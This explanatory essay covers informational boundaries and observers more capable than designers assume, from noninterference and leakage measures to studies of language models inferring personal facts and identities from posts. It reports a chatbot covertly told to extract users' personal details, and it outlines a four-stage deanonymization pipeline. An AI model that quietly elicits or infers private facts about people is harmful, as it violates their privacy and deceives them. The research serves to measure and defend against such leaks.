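# Informational boundaries and observers more capable than the designer assumed

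## What is an informational boundary, and where does the observer enter its definition?

An informational boundary is a requirement that the outputs of a system or a person reveal no more than a stated amount about a secret to a stated class of observers. A hospital relies on one when it publishes statistics without names, a bank when it encrypts the traffic between a customer's phone and its servers, and a blogger when posting under a pseudonym. In each case, somebody has judged that strangers will not learn certain things from what reaches them.

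Several fields study how to make that judgement well. Researchers in information-flow security ask whether a program's public behaviour depends on its private data. Privacy researchers ask what a published table reveals about one person in it, and cryptographers ask what an eavesdropper can learn from an encrypted message. More recently, some researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, have used boundaries to describe what an AI should leave alone in a person.

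The *secret* is information that an informational boundary should keep from the observer, such as a salary, a diagnosis, an encryption key or a yes-or-no answer. An *output* is anything the observer can see, whether or not anybody intended it as a message, including text on a screen, the time a reply takes, the size of a data packet and the background of a photograph. The *observer* is the person, company, program or AI model that draws conclusions from the outputs.

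An observer is defined by what it sees, what it already knows, and what it can compute. Suppose a firm announces that the average salary in a certain team is 50,000 euros and, a month later, that it is 52,000. Some readers also know that the team had five members, that one person joined in between, and that nobody else's pay changed. This is *background knowledge*, which is whatever an observer knows before seeing the output. A reader who has it can calculate that the newcomer earns 62,000 euros (six times 52,000 minus five times 50,000). A reader who lacks the second figure, the background knowledge, or the ability to do the arithmetic cannot work out the newcomer's salary.

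Whoever approved the announcement presumably pictured a reader who lacked at least one of these. That reader is the *assumed observer*, the one the designer had in mind when judging the output safe. Actual observers may see more, know more or compute more. When they do, the designer gets no warning, because the output has not changed.

An informational boundary covers the whole path from secret to output, including any computation in between. Access control and encryption cover less. Sabelfeld and Myers (2003), in *Language-Based Information-Flow Security*, a survey of three decades of research, point out that access control limits which programs may open a file but not what they then do with its contents. Encryption protects a message in transit between two computers but gives no assurance about what the receiving computer does after decrypting it.

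The "stated amount" can be zero, but many useful systems have to reveal something. A login page that compares a guess with the stored password must reply yes or no, and every reply tells a stranger something about the password, even if it is only that one guess was wrong. Bastys, Piessens and Sabelfeld (2018), in *Prudent Design Principles for Information Flow Control*, use a checker of this kind to illustrate declassification, the deliberate release of a limited fact about a secret. They also show how a permitted release can reveal more than intended. A program may be allowed to publish the average of many private numbers, but if it first overwrites all of them with copies of one, the average is that number.

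### Noninterference

The strictest boundary lets no information through. Its standard form is *noninterference*, which *Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) proposed for systems that several people share, such as a computer whose users hold clearances from unclassified up to top secret. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group can see.

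To put this in symbols, they model the system as a state machine. It starts in a fixed state, each command from a user may move it to a new state, and a function, *out*, gives what any user sees in any state. Let w be a sequence of commands from various users, and write view(u, w) for what *out* gives user u after the machine has carried out w. Now strike from w every command that came from a group G, and write w∖G for the shortened sequence. Group G does not interfere with user u if, for every possible w,

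view(u, w) = view(u, w∖G).

User u sees exactly what u would have seen if G had issued no commands. One of their examples shows how strict this is. Suppose that the commands to create, write, modify or delete a certain file do not interfere with u, and that the file did not exist at the start. Then the file must continue to appear nonexistent to u, whatever anyone has since done to it.

Later work mostly states the idea for programs, and compares two runs where Goguen and Meseguer compared two lists of commands. Chong (2012), in lecture slides from Harvard, gives the common form. Let s₁ and s₂ be two starting states, let c(s) be the state in which program c ends when it starts from s, and let ≈ mean "looks the same to the observer", so that every variable the observer can read has the same value in both. The program is noninterfering if, for all s₁ and s₂,

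s₁ ≈ s₂ implies c(s₁) ≈ c(s₂).

If a program runs twice with the same public data but different secrets, and the observer can never tell the two runs apart, the secret has had no influence on anything the observer sees.

The comparison needs two runs because a single run may not show the leak. Sabelfeld and Myers give a program that sets a public variable to 0, then changes it to 1 if a secret number is odd. When the secret is even, the program writes nothing after the first step, so a monitor that checks for suspicious writes detects none. But anyone who reads the 0 still learns that the secret is even.

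The observer enters the definition through the sign ≈. Someone must decide which differences between two runs the observer could notice, and Chong lists the choices: whether the observer can read memory locations or only outputs, whether it can do so throughout the run or only at the beginning and end, and whether it can tell if the program finishes and how long it takes. Each added ability makes it harder for two runs to look the same, so a program that passes under one set of choices can fail under another.

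Some of the differences are physical. A smart card draws its power from the terminal it is inserted into, so a malicious terminal can measure the card's power use from moment to moment. A program that leaks nothing in an abstract model without power use may therefore leak on the card. Sabelfeld and Myers conclude that a system protects confidential information only relative to a model of what attackers and users can observe.

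In the 1982 version, the function *out* takes the place of ≈. Goguen and Meseguer assume that it contains all the information the system gives its users. They add that users may also learn things outside the system, but they do not try to describe this. Their introduction also sets aside the problem of users who infer unauthorised information, by logic or statistics, from information they are authorised to have. So they stipulate the first part of the observer, what it sees, in the definition and leave out most of the second part.

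The omission matters because people can infer a secret from public data even when no program has read the secret. If a public calendar shows weekly visits to an oncology ward, the neighbours can guess the diagnosis. Software that displays the calendar without reading the medical file still satisfies noninterference, because changing the diagnosis in the file doesn't change what appears on the screen.

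The definition doesn't need to mention the third part, computing power. If two runs give identical views, even an observer with unlimited computing power can't tell them apart, so exact independence may be an exception to the claim that every boundary depends on its observer. However, the equality covers only the views in the model, and the next example depends on an event that the model leaves out.

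### A program that counts and then hangs

Askarov, Hunt and colleagues (2008), in *Termination-Insensitive Noninterference Leaks More Than Just a Bit*, start from a program that takes three lines to write down:

```
for i = 0 to the largest number
    print i
    if i = secret then loop forever
```

If the secret is 3, the program prints 0, 1, 2, 3 and then nothing more. The last number printed is the secret.

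Three tools for checking information flow, Jif, FlowCaml and the SPARK Examiner, nevertheless accepted this program as secure. Their analysis derives from a method that Dorothy and Peter Denning published in 1977. The tools allow the printing because the length of its loop does not depend on the secret. Only the last line depends on the secret, and they allow it because it neither prints anything nor changes a public variable. The tools reject a second program, which behaves identically but is written to count from 0 up to the secret and then hang, because the secret controls its printing loop.

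Designers of such tools ignored hanging on purpose. To account for it, a tool would have to either prove that loops end, which is difficult, or forbid every loop that depends on a secret, which rules out many harmless programs. The harm from ignoring it also looked small. The usual definition compared only the final results of runs that finish, and Chong notes in later slides that this implicitly assumes an attacker who ignores all executions that fail to terminate. In that setting, whether a run hangs is a single yes-or-no signal, which reveals at most one bit per run.

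The estimate fails if the observer can see outputs while the program is running. The counting program gives such an observer a new yes-or-no signal after every number. Under the older definition, even a program that prints the secret and then hangs would count as secure, because it has no finished runs to compare.

To find out how bad leaks of this type can get, Askarov and colleagues describe an attacker that sees the outputs as they arrive and can tell when the program has hung. It knows the program and the public inputs, and it makes perfect deductions from all this. They represent what the attacker has learned as the set of secret values that fit the observations so far. With a two-bit secret, the set begins as {0, 1, 2, 3}. The program prints 0 whatever the secret is, so the set stays the same. The set then shrinks to {0} if the program hangs, or to {1, 2, 3} if it prints 1.

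They then write a new definition for programs with outputs that matches what the tools enforce. It allows the attacker to learn something from the appearance of another output, but nothing from its value. A deterministic program can therefore do only one of two things at any step: produce the one possible next output or produce no further output.

The possibilities form a tree with a single trunk and at most one twig at each step, so after t outputs the tree has at most t + 1 ends. A secret of N bits has 2ᴺ possible values. To identify every value with certainty, an attacker needs a separate end for each, so t must be at least 2ᴺ − 1. The whole secret can leak, but only by enumeration, and no program that satisfies the definition can do essentially better than the one that counts, which leaks a 10-bit secret within 1,024 outputs.

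An attacker might settle for a good guess. If all values are equally likely, each end of the tree allows one guess and adds 1/2ᴺ to the chance of being right. The total is at most (t + 1)/2ᴺ, compared with 1/2ᴺ for a blind guess, so watching the program raises the attacker's chance by at most t/2ᴺ. For a 128-bit secret, the increase after a billion outputs is at most about 3 × 10⁻³⁰.

The same researchers ran a version of the program in FlowCaml. It stored each number in shared memory, and a second process checked the number at intervals. If the number had not changed, the second process concluded that the program had hung. This leaked a 32-bit secret in under six seconds on a 3 GHz machine. At that rate, a credit card number, which they put at 50 bits, would take about eighteen and a half days, and a 128-bit encryption key would take too long to be feasible.

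Greater intelligence does not weaken this guarantee, since the attacker in the proof already deduces perfectly. The guarantee depends on the leak being slow and on the secret being uniformly random, which is an assumption about the attacker's background knowledge. Without that assumption, the same argument gives a weaker bound, under which the chance of a correct guess can reach the combined probability of the t + 1 most likely values. Suppose the 128 bits hold a password, and the programmer has a list of the thousand most common passwords. A program that goes down the list, printing a number for each entry and then hanging if that entry matches, still passes the check. It reveals any password on the list within a thousand outputs.

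A decade later, Bastys and colleagues rewrote the counting program in JavaScript. If the attacker can observe the intermediate outputs, they judge the program insecure under the definition that takes progress into account. If not, they judge it secure under the definition that ignores progress, and JSFlow, a JavaScript interpreter that tracks secret data, accepts it. They recommend that designers first model what attackers can observe and trigger, then derive the definition of security from that model. They also warn about security proofs that hold for an abstraction that omits whole classes of attack.

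The advice is sound, but the attacker model becomes the difficult part, because the designer still has to know what attackers can observe.

### Critch's boundary around a living system

Information-flow researchers draw a boundary around a program, while the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch draws one around a living thing, such as a bacterium, a person or humanity as a whole. In *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, Critch (2022) wants a definition that could eventually be used to specify for an AI system what it means to respect a human being, and that could also apply to older problems such as keeping an AI inside a "box" with restricted output channels.

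The definition divides the state of the world at each time t into four parts. The interior, which Critch calls the viscera, is Vₜ. The active boundary, Aₜ, consists of the features that the interior mostly controls, roughly the system's actions. The passive boundary, Pₜ, consists of the features that the surroundings mostly control, roughly the system's perceptions. Everything else is the environment, Eₜ. For a person, thoughts belong to the interior, speech to the active boundary, and the light falling on the retina to the passive boundary. Together, the four variables describe the world in full detail.

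In the ideal case the environment affects the interior only by way of the boundary, and the interior affects the environment only by way of the boundary. Real organisms fall short of this, and Critch measures the shortfall with conditional mutual information. The expression I(X; Y | Z) stands for the average number of bits that X reveals about Y to someone who already knows Z. It is zero exactly when X adds nothing about Y once Z is known. The two measures are:

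Infiltration = Agg over t of I( (Vₜ₊₁, Aₜ₊₁) ; Eₜ | Vₜ, Aₜ, Pₜ )

Exfiltration = Agg over t of I( (Pₜ₊₁, Eₜ₊₁) ; Vₜ | Aₜ, Pₜ, Eₜ )

"Agg" combines the values for all time steps, such as by taking their average or maximum. Infiltration is the environment's influence on the next interior and the next action that does not pass through the boundary. Exfiltration is the information about the interior that the next perceptions and the next environment contain, beyond what the boundary and the old environment already provided. The boundary is perfect when both are zero.

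These formulas do not include an observer, which is an advantage over noninterference as far as computing power is concerned. Mutual information measures any statistical dependence, whether or not anyone could exploit it. If a copy of the secret crosses the boundary after passing through a reversible function that no existing computer can reverse, mutual information still counts that copy in full.

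The other two parts of the observer return to the definition as modelling choices. Mutual information is relative to a probability distribution, here one over complete histories of the world. If that distribution gives the interior only one possible state, exfiltration is zero even with a brain scanner running, because there is no uncertainty for the scanner to remove. Someone has to specify which histories are possible and how likely each is, which is the same kind of statement as a description of an observer's background knowledge.

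Someone also has to choose the variables, and that choice affects what counts as exfiltration. For example, a thermal camera that picks up fear from a person's face causes exfiltration if skin temperature belongs to the interior, but not if it belongs to the active boundary. Critch would sort features by which side controls them more, and suggests using the Shapley value, a standard rule for dividing credit for a joint result. In the comments, Scott Garrabrant, another alignment researcher, called the assumption of an exact split "especially unrealistic" and expected some parts of the boundary to seem controlled by both sides, or by neither.

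A more serious limit, for anyone who wants to keep secrets, is that exfiltration is conditioned on the state of the boundary, so it leaves out whatever the boundary already reveals. For example, a person's interior might hold a fresh coin toss at each moment. If the person's face shows the toss and a bystander writes down what the face showed, the notebook, which is part of the next environment, contains the secret exactly. Exfiltration is still zero, because the notebook adds nothing for someone who already knows the state of the face. If the face instead stays blank and a scanner copies the toss from the brain into the notebook, the notebook has the same contents, but exfiltration is one bit.

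What a good predictor infers from a person's visible actions therefore does not count as exfiltration. Bystanders who read faces badly and a machine that reads them superbly both score zero, although the machine may learn everything. *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* (2023), a plain-language account of Critch's definition, accepts this. It classes an environment's direct reading of a mind as exfiltration, but treats other people's reading of someone's words and actions as the way a person is supposed to affect the world. It uses the term "boundary violation" only for infiltration. It also says that a person who thought someone might predict them well, and who disliked the idea, would probably take evasive action. This assumes the person has a fair idea of how good the predictor is.

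The choice is defensible for Critch's purpose, which is to describe respect for a system's way of making decisions. Critch's example is two single-celled organisms that open up to each other to exchange DNA. Each crosses the other's boundary without violating it, because each acts in accordance with the other's decision rule. Speech and gesture are also things people choose to send out. But as a standard of confidentiality, the measure leaves out everything an observer infers from behaviour.

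Critch describes the construction as an approximate directed Markov blanket. A Markov blanket is a set of variables that, once known, makes what is inside statistically independent of what is outside. In *The Emperor’s New Markov Blankets*, Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues argue that these blankets began as part of a modeller's description of a system, but that some theorists of life and mind now treat them as real boundaries in the world. They argue that treating them this way requires metaphysical assumptions that the mathematics does not supply.

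Noninterference requires somebody to state what the observer can see, and Critch's measure requires a distribution and a choice of variables. The system alone does not determine any of these. The thesis to test is that, in general, one can certify a boundary only against a modelled observer, and that the certificate does not cover an observer who sees, knows or computes more than the model allows.

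## How can the same output tell one observer nothing and another everything?

Critch's measures use Shannon's mutual information, which is the same whether or not an observer can extract the secret from the output. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) proposed an alternative, *V-information*, in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. It measures how much an output improves prediction of a secret for an observer limited to a given set V of prediction methods.

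### How V-information works

The first step is to choose V, which Xu and colleagues call the predictive family. Each member f of V is a rule that takes an output x and returns a probability for every possible value of the secret. It must also return probabilities when given no output, a case written f[∅]. V might contain every logistic regression, every neural network up to a certain size, or every program that finishes within a second.

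V must also meet a condition called optional ignorance. If a rule in V can return certain probabilities when given an output, V must also contain a rule that always returns those probabilities, with or without an output. The observer can therefore ignore the output, so having it never makes the best available prediction worse.

The next step is to score the rules. A rule that gave probability p to the true value of the secret pays a penalty of −log₂ p bits. Certainty in the truth costs nothing, a fifty-fifty guess costs 1 bit, and giving the truth only a 1% chance costs about 6.6 bits. For a secret S and an output X, the V-entropy is the lowest average penalty that the rules in V can reach, first without the output and then with it:

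H_V(S) = minimum over f in V of the average of −log₂ f[∅](S)

H_V(S | X) = minimum over f in V of the average of −log₂ f[X](S)

If the rules only approach a lowest value without reaching it, the definition uses the value they approach. V-information is the difference between the two entropies:

I_V(X → S) = H_V(S) − H_V(S | X).

When V contains every possible rule, the best one returns the true probabilities, and V-information becomes Shannon's mutual information. Narrower families give other familiar quantities. For example, if V contains only linear predictions with a fixed bell-shaped error, V-information is the variance that an ordinary linear regression explains.

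### Two coins and an XOR

Let the secret S be a fair coin toss, recorded as 0 or 1, and let A be a second, independent fair toss. The output is the pair (A, B), where B = A XOR S. XOR is an operation that gives 0 when its two inputs are equal and 1 when they differ. The four possible cases are equally likely:

| A | B = A XOR S | S |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

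Suppose the observer can only use logistic regression on the two bits. It computes a score z = c + uA + vB, with fixed numbers c, u and v, and gives S = 1 the probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). To predict well, it needs low scores in the first and last rows and high scores in the two middle rows. But the scores in the first and last rows have the same sum as those in the middle rows, 2c + u + v, so any choice that lowers the penalty in some rows raises it in others. Because the penalty is a convex function of the score, the increases at least cancel the reductions, and the average penalty can't fall below 1 bit, the penalty for a fifty-fifty guess. The observer's average penalty without the output is also 1 bit, so its V-information is exactly 0.

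An observer that can compute XOR takes A XOR B, which always equals S. Its penalty falls from 1 bit to 0, so it gains 1 bit, the whole secret.

Now suppose a third party computes A XOR B and passes the result to the weak observer. Logistic regression on this single bit can get arbitrarily close to certainty with a large enough weight. The weak observer therefore gains the full bit, although the third party knew nothing about the secret except what was in the original output.

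Under the data processing inequality in Shannon's theory, processing an output cannot increase its mutual information with a secret. This holds here for the unlimited observer, since the pair and its XOR both contain 1 bit about S. For the weak observer, taking the XOR raises the V-information from 0 bits to 1. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, point out that Xu and colleagues didn't explicitly prove that V-information can violate the inequality, but the coin example proves it for logistic regression.

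Xu and colleagues illustrate the violation with RSA encryption. An observer with unlimited computing power could calculate the plaintext from the ciphertext or the reverse, so both have the same mutual information with anything one might want to predict. For an observer limited to ordinary language processing, the ciphertext has close to zero V-information, and decrypting it increases that amount.

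A designer who has certified an output against weak observers must therefore also consider anyone else who might process it. The inequality fails for the coins because the third party did something no rule in V can do. If V also contained every rule that applies logistic regression to the XOR, the third party's help would make no difference, because the observer could already make the same predictions from the original pair.

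Meyer, Raza and colleagues (2025), in *Computational relative entropy*, prove a result of this kind for a much broader class of observers. They study how well an observer can tell two quantum states apart when the numbers of steps and copies can grow only polynomially, meaning no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Processing that is also polynomial cannot make the states easier to tell apart. So V should include the abilities of everyone who might process the output before the final reader sees it. If readers can paste a text into an AI model, V has to include what the model can do.

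### Estimating a leak from samples

Designers seldom know the exact probabilities that connect secrets to outputs, but they may have N examples of both. They can find the rule in V that predicts best on these examples, with and without the output, and take the difference between the two penalties. Xu and colleagues prove how far this estimate can be from the truth. Assume that the logarithm of the probability that a rule assigns always lies between −B and B. Then, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, the error is at most

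4R + 2B √(2 ln(1/δ) / N).

Here R is the Rademacher complexity of the family, which measures how well its rules can fit noise in N examples. It is larger for richer families and typically shrinks as 1/√N.

If B = 5, no rule gives the truth less than about a 1 in 150 chance. At 99% confidence with 10,000 examples, the second term alone is then about 0.47 bits, nearly half of a yes-or-no secret. With a million examples, it falls to 0.047 bits. This is a worst-case bound and actual errors may be much smaller, but a designer who wants to prove that a leak is tiny needs a lot of data. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) adds that such estimates assume the examples used to find the best rule and those used to test it come from the same distribution. A figure measured on last year's outputs may not hold if people have since changed what they write.

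The guarantee also covers only the V that the designer chose. A million examples of the two coins would confirm that logistic regression learns nothing from them, while an observer who can compute XOR would be right every time.

Xu and colleagues found the same problem in work on fairness. Several existing methods try to turn personal records into features that no longer reveal a sensitive attribute such as gender or age. They train the features against an adversary, a model that tries to predict the attribute. Xu and colleagues tested such features on three standard datasets against three types of adversary. The features usually leaked more to the other types than to the type they had been trained against.

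In one case, features were trained to hide a sensitive attribute from a predictor that takes a weighted average over similar records. A simple two-layer neural network, which was a different kind of model but did not need to be much more powerful, then recovered the attribute with an AUC of 0.857. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

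Estimating mutual information directly with the common neural estimators does not avoid the choice of V, because they also search within a limited family. They approximate a lower bound on the true value. *Separating Measurement Failures from Defence Failures in Split Language-Model Privacy* (2026) discusses this for language models whose computation is split between a local and a remote part. Earlier evaluations had reported near-zero estimates of how much the protected internal signals leaked. The paper treats these estimates as "finite non-detections by a particular neural family", because a lower bound near zero is compatible with a large leak. A second estimator that also gives a lower bound does not change this.

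### Recent work on limited observers

Finzi and colleagues also object that V-information limits the time needed to apply a rule but not the time needed to find it. The best rule in V may be impossible to discover without unlimited data. This makes V-information a cautious measure of leakage, but it may greatly overstate what a real observer can do.

They propose *time-bounded entropy* instead. From all programs that run within a time limit, they pick the one with the smallest sum of length in bits and average penalty. That program's average penalty is the time-bounded entropy, the part of the data that still looks random. Its length is the *epiplexity*, the amount of structure the observer has to learn. When they estimate these quantities with neural networks, a single computing budget covers both training and using the network.

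Their clearest example is a pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short random seed into a long string that no polynomial-time observer can tell from true randomness. Suppose a 128-bit seed produces a million bits. The string's Shannon entropy is at most 128 bits, since the seed determines the whole string. If such generators exist, as cryptographers generally believe, the string's time-bounded entropy for a polynomial-time observer is close to a million bits.

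Many outputs fall between fully readable and apparently random. Finzi and colleagues trained language models to predict the state of a row of 64 cells, each 0 or 1, after 48 updates under a fixed rule. The starting row always determined the final one, so an observer with unlimited computing power would have had no uncertainty about the result. Under one rule the models soon predicted almost perfectly, under another they made no progress, and under a third they kept improving as the available computing power grew.

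The third case is the worrying one for someone checking a boundary. They might find little in such an output when testing with a small model, but that result would become outdated as computing budgets grew. Repeating the test with several budgets would at least show whether the predictions improve with more computation.

In *Generalized and Unified Equivalences between Hardness and Pseudoentropy*, Hu and Vadhan (2025) study how a secret can look more random to a limited observer than it is. They build on an earlier theorem about short secrets. If no feasible algorithm can guess the secret from the output with a chance noticeably above, for example, 1 in 8, then feasible observers can't tell the secret from some substitute value that even an unlimited observer could guess at most 1 time in 8. The converse also holds. Hu and Vadhan extend this kind of equivalence to a broad class of entropy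 measures and show that a single efficient predictor can be essentially the best under many of them. For short secrets, the choice of observer may therefore matter more than the choice of entropy measure.

For long secrets, the choice of measure can matter a great deal. *Fully Quantum Computational Entropies* (2025) compares two definitions of computational entropy. One is based on whether a limited observer can tell the data from something truly random, and the other on how well the observer can guess the data. For the million-bit string above, the first gives nearly a million bits, while the second gives at most 128, because an observer can guess the seed and run the generator. An observer's chance of guessing the whole string is therefore better than the first figure suggests, although 1 in 2¹²⁸ is still negligible.

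Meyer and colleagues also describe an effect they call catalysis. They construct two quantum states that a limited observer cannot tell apart, and a third state that is the same in both cases, so it contains no information about which of the two is present. An observer who also receives the third state can tell the first two apart. Something that looks irrelevant to a secret can therefore help an observer extract it. Background knowledge often works in the same way.

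### What the observer already knows

The coin example shows that an observer's background knowledge matters separately from its computing power. Suppose the output is only B, the XOR of the secret and the other toss, A. B is 0 or 1 with equal probability whatever the secret is, so an observer who doesn't know A learns nothing about the secret from B, even with unlimited computing power. An observer who already knows A can recover the whole secret by XORing A with B.

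Background knowledge usually shifts probabilities without settling the matter. Suppose a pseudonymous blogger writes about being "stuck at the Teapot again", and two readers each start out thinking there is a 1% chance that the blogger lives in a certain city. The first has never heard of the Teapot and thinks people anywhere are equally likely to write this. The second knows that locals call a roundabout the Teapot, and judges that a resident is 200 times as likely as a non-resident to write the phrase. These numbers are invented for illustration.

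Bayes' rule gives the new odds:

odds after = odds before × (chance of the phrase from a resident / chance of the phrase from anyone else).

Both readers start with odds of 1 to 99. The first multiplies them by 1 and stays at 1%, while the second multiplies them by 200 and gets 200 to 99, or about 67%. They do the same easy calculation on the same five words and differ only in a piece of local knowledge.

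V-information can obscure this difference. It uses the best rule in V, and if V is limited only by size or speed, it includes any rule within that limit, even one with the nickname built in. The measure then treats every observer with that much computing power as if it also had the local knowledge. This is often unrealistic for a person, but more plausible for a language model trained on a large part of the public internet. Later sections describe how much such models infer from real text.

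*Computing Maximal Per-Record Leakage and Leakage-Distortion Functions for Privacy Mechanisms* (2026) calculates leakage against adversaries whose background knowledge is bounded by an entropy constraint, a condition on how uncertain they are before seeing the output. This is more realistic than assuming that adversaries know nothing or everything, but someone still has to set the bound. A later section covers measures that take the worst case over all observers.

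### Why the gain is not enough

A third reader has followed the blog for years and, from earlier posts, already gives the city a 90% chance. Assume that the new phrase is an independent clue with the same factor of 200. The odds rise from 9 to 1 to 1,800 to 1, and the probability to 99.94%. If the blogger does live there, the three readers compare as follows:

| Reader | Before | After | Gain in bits |
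|---|---|---|---|
| Does not know the nickname | 1% | 1% | 0 |
| Knows the nickname | 1% | 67% | 6.1 |
| Knows the nickname and the earlier posts | 90% | 99.94% | 0.15 |

The gain is the fall in the penalty −log₂ p for this one output. By this measure, the third reader gained very little from the phrase, yet is now almost certain where the blogger lives. A tester who reported only the gain would make the best-informed observer look nearly harmless, and one who reported only the final accuracy would blame the phrase for what the earlier posts had already revealed. Testers need the gain to judge the output and the final accuracy to judge the danger to the person.

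The same thing can happen when the observers differ in method instead of knowledge. Suppose a secret is "yes" with 90% probability, and a crude observer can answer only "certainly yes", "certainly no" or "fifty-fifty". Without an output, it has to choose fifty-fifty, because being certain and wrong carries an infinite penalty, so its expected penalty starts at 1 bit. A better observer can say "90%" and starts at about 0.47 bits. If an output then reveals the secret, both end at 0, and the crude observer has gained more than twice as much. V-information can therefore fall when V grows, although Xu and colleagues prove that the penalty remaining after the output never rises.

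*Refining a Quantitative Information Flow Metric* (2012) examines how a program could leak more bits than it takes to store the secret, when the leak is measured as the improvement in the accuracy of an attacker's belief. This can happen when the attacker starts out confident and wrong. An attacker who gives the true answer to a yes-or-no question a 1% chance, and then learns the truth, gains 6.6 bits by this measure, although the secret is only one bit long.

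Final accuracy also has to mean closeness to the truth, since an observer's confidence can be misleading. Soares, Alvim and Fernandes (2025), in *A new measure for dynamic leakage based on quantitative information flow*, discuss a secret that is 00 with probability 7/8, and 10 or 11 with probability 1/16 each. When an output rules out 00, the observer learns the first bit of the secret, but its uncertainty rises from about 0.67 bits to 1 bit because 10 and 11 are equally likely. Subtracting the new uncertainty from the old therefore gives a negative leak. Soares and colleagues avoid this by basing the observer's guess on one probability distribution, which represents its beliefs, and scoring the guess against another, which represents the best available account of the truth.

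A real observer may also perform worse than the best rule in its family. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) describes two systems, one that always classifies correctly and one that is wrong half the time. The V-information is one bit for both, because it depends on the best available rule, which the second system doesn't use. So if a tester watches one model fail to find a secret, the failure may come from how that model was used, and a better prompt or a little more training might change the result.

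## How much do AI models infer about people from their ordinary writing?

The blogger at the Teapot is invented, but since 2023 researchers have measured the same kind of inference on real writing. Some study *attribute inference*, which means working out a personal fact, such as age or location, from material that does not state it. Others study *deanonymization*, which means naming the person behind an anonymous or pseudonymous record.

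### Personal facts from Reddit comments

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) was an early broad test of attribute inference by language models. Its opening example is a comment complaining about a "nasty intersection" on the way to work, where the writer always gets stuck "waiting for a hook turn". The comment names no city, but GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, placed the writer in Melbourne because the city is known for hook turns. The researchers made up the comment, modelling it on real ones, to protect the people in their data.

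The researchers tested nine models on 520 Reddit profiles containing 5,814 comments from 2012 to early 2016. All the comments came from discussion forums (subreddits) where personal details were likely to come up. The researchers spent about 112 hours reading the profiles and labeling what they could tell about eight attributes: age, sex, education, occupation, relationship status, location, place of birth and income. They kept the 1,066 labels of which they were at least "quite certain" and asked the models to infer the same facts.

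GPT-4's first guess matched the label 85.5% of the time, and one of its first three guesses matched 95.2% of the time. Its first guesses matched most often for sex (97.8%) and least often for income (62.5%). For location, they matched 86.2% of the time. The models cost about 1/100 as much as human labellers and took about 1/240 of the time.

These accuracies include correct guesses an observer could have made without reading anything. Someone who always guessed the more common sex would be right at least half the time. A blind guess at a person's city would almost always be wrong, so the location result is more impressive.

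The labellers also rated how hard each fact was to infer, from 1 to 5. Accuracy mostly fell as difficulty rose, but GPT-4 did better at level 4 than at level 3. Level 3 required more reasoning, while level 4 often required the labellers to look something up, such as a local drink. A model does not need to look up the drink if its training data covered it. After a commercial tool removed every place name, organisation and date it could detect, GPT-4 still inferred about 55% of locations correctly from dialect and context.

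An observer that can ask questions may learn more than one that only reads. To test this, Staab and colleagues gave a chatbot a hidden instruction to find out its users' age, sex and place of residence while making pleasant conversation. For ethical reasons, GPT-4 also played the users, and was told not to reveal these facts. Over 224 conversations, the chatbot inferred 59.2% of the facts correctly.

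The study's main weakness is that its answer key consists of the researchers' own judgements. A model lost a point when it was right and the labeller was wrong, and it got no credit for noticing something that every labeller had missed. Such a test can show that a model approaches human performance, but it can hardly show that a model exceeds it. A partial exception is a set of 51 labels for which the labellers had needed to see which subreddit a comment came from (a Houston forum, for example). The models were not shown the subreddit, but GPT-4 inferred many of these labels from the comments alone.

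### From a profile to a name

Inferring a writer's attributes does not by itself identify them. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (February 2026), Lermen, Swanson and colleagues tested whether models could also work out who the writer was. Earlier attacks had mostly needed structured data. The best-known one matched anonymous film ratings released by Netflix with public ratings on the film site IMDb. Identifying people from ordinary posts was harder and took an investigator many hours.

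Testing deanonymization requires users whose identities are already known, so Lermen and colleagues began with 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. A model summarised each user's posts and removed names, usernames and links. An AI agent with web search then tried to identify each user from the summary. It named 226 people correctly and 25 incorrectly, and mostly abstained on the others. Its *recall*, the share of all targets it named correctly, was 67%. Its *precision*, the share of its answers that were correct, was 90%. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

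The researchers also ran the agent on people who had not identified themselves. The AI company Anthropic had published partly redacted interviews with 125 scientists about how they use AI, and 33 of them had described their past research. The agent proposed names for 11 of the 33. The researchers had to check these matches by hand, and they judged nine to be correct but could not be certain.

When an agent uses a commercial search engine, it is hard to tell how much the model contributes, so the researchers built a second system that works on a fixed set of candidates in four stages. In the *extract* stage, a model summarizes the interests, career, location and other clues in each person's posts. The *search* stage converts each summary into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar summaries get similar numbers, and picks out the nearest candidates. In the *reason* stage, a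 model reads this shortlist and chooses the best match or none. The *calibrate* stage gives each match a confidence score so that the attacker can discard the doubtful ones.

They used this system to search about 89,000 Hacker News users for the accounts that matched 987 LinkedIn profiles. With the confidence threshold set so that 99% of answers were correct, an adapted version of the Netflix method found 0.1% of the matching accounts, embeddings alone found 4.4%, and the full system found 45.1%. Part of the full system's result came from letting the model reason for longer, since it found only 36.0% on a low reasoning setting. When the threshold was set so that 90% of answers were correct, the two reasoning settings did about equally well.

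How much people had written also mattered. In another test, the system was given only people's opinions about films and tried to match their comments in a large film forum with their comments in smaller ones. With 90% of its matches correct, it found 3.1% of people who had mentioned one film in both places, and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

Lermen and colleagues warn that their test profiles are probably easier to identify than most, since people who link to their LinkedIn page may not care much about anonymity. They expect recall to be lower for others, but argue that an attacker should not make more wrong guesses about them. Even if that is true, precision would fall. If the agent had correctly named 50 cautious users instead of 226, and still made 25 mistakes, only two thirds of its answers would have been right.

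In most of these tests, every target also had a true match among the candidates. A real attacker can't assume this. Let π be the share of targets who have a match, r the share of those whom the attacker names correctly, and w the share of those whom the attacker names incorrectly. Let f be the share of people without a match whom the attacker names anyway. Then

precision = πr / (πr + πw + (1 − π)f).

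Suppose r is 50% and both w and f are 1%. If everyone has a match, precision is 98%. If only one target in a hundred has a match, precision falls to 33%, even though the attacker is no worse at the task.

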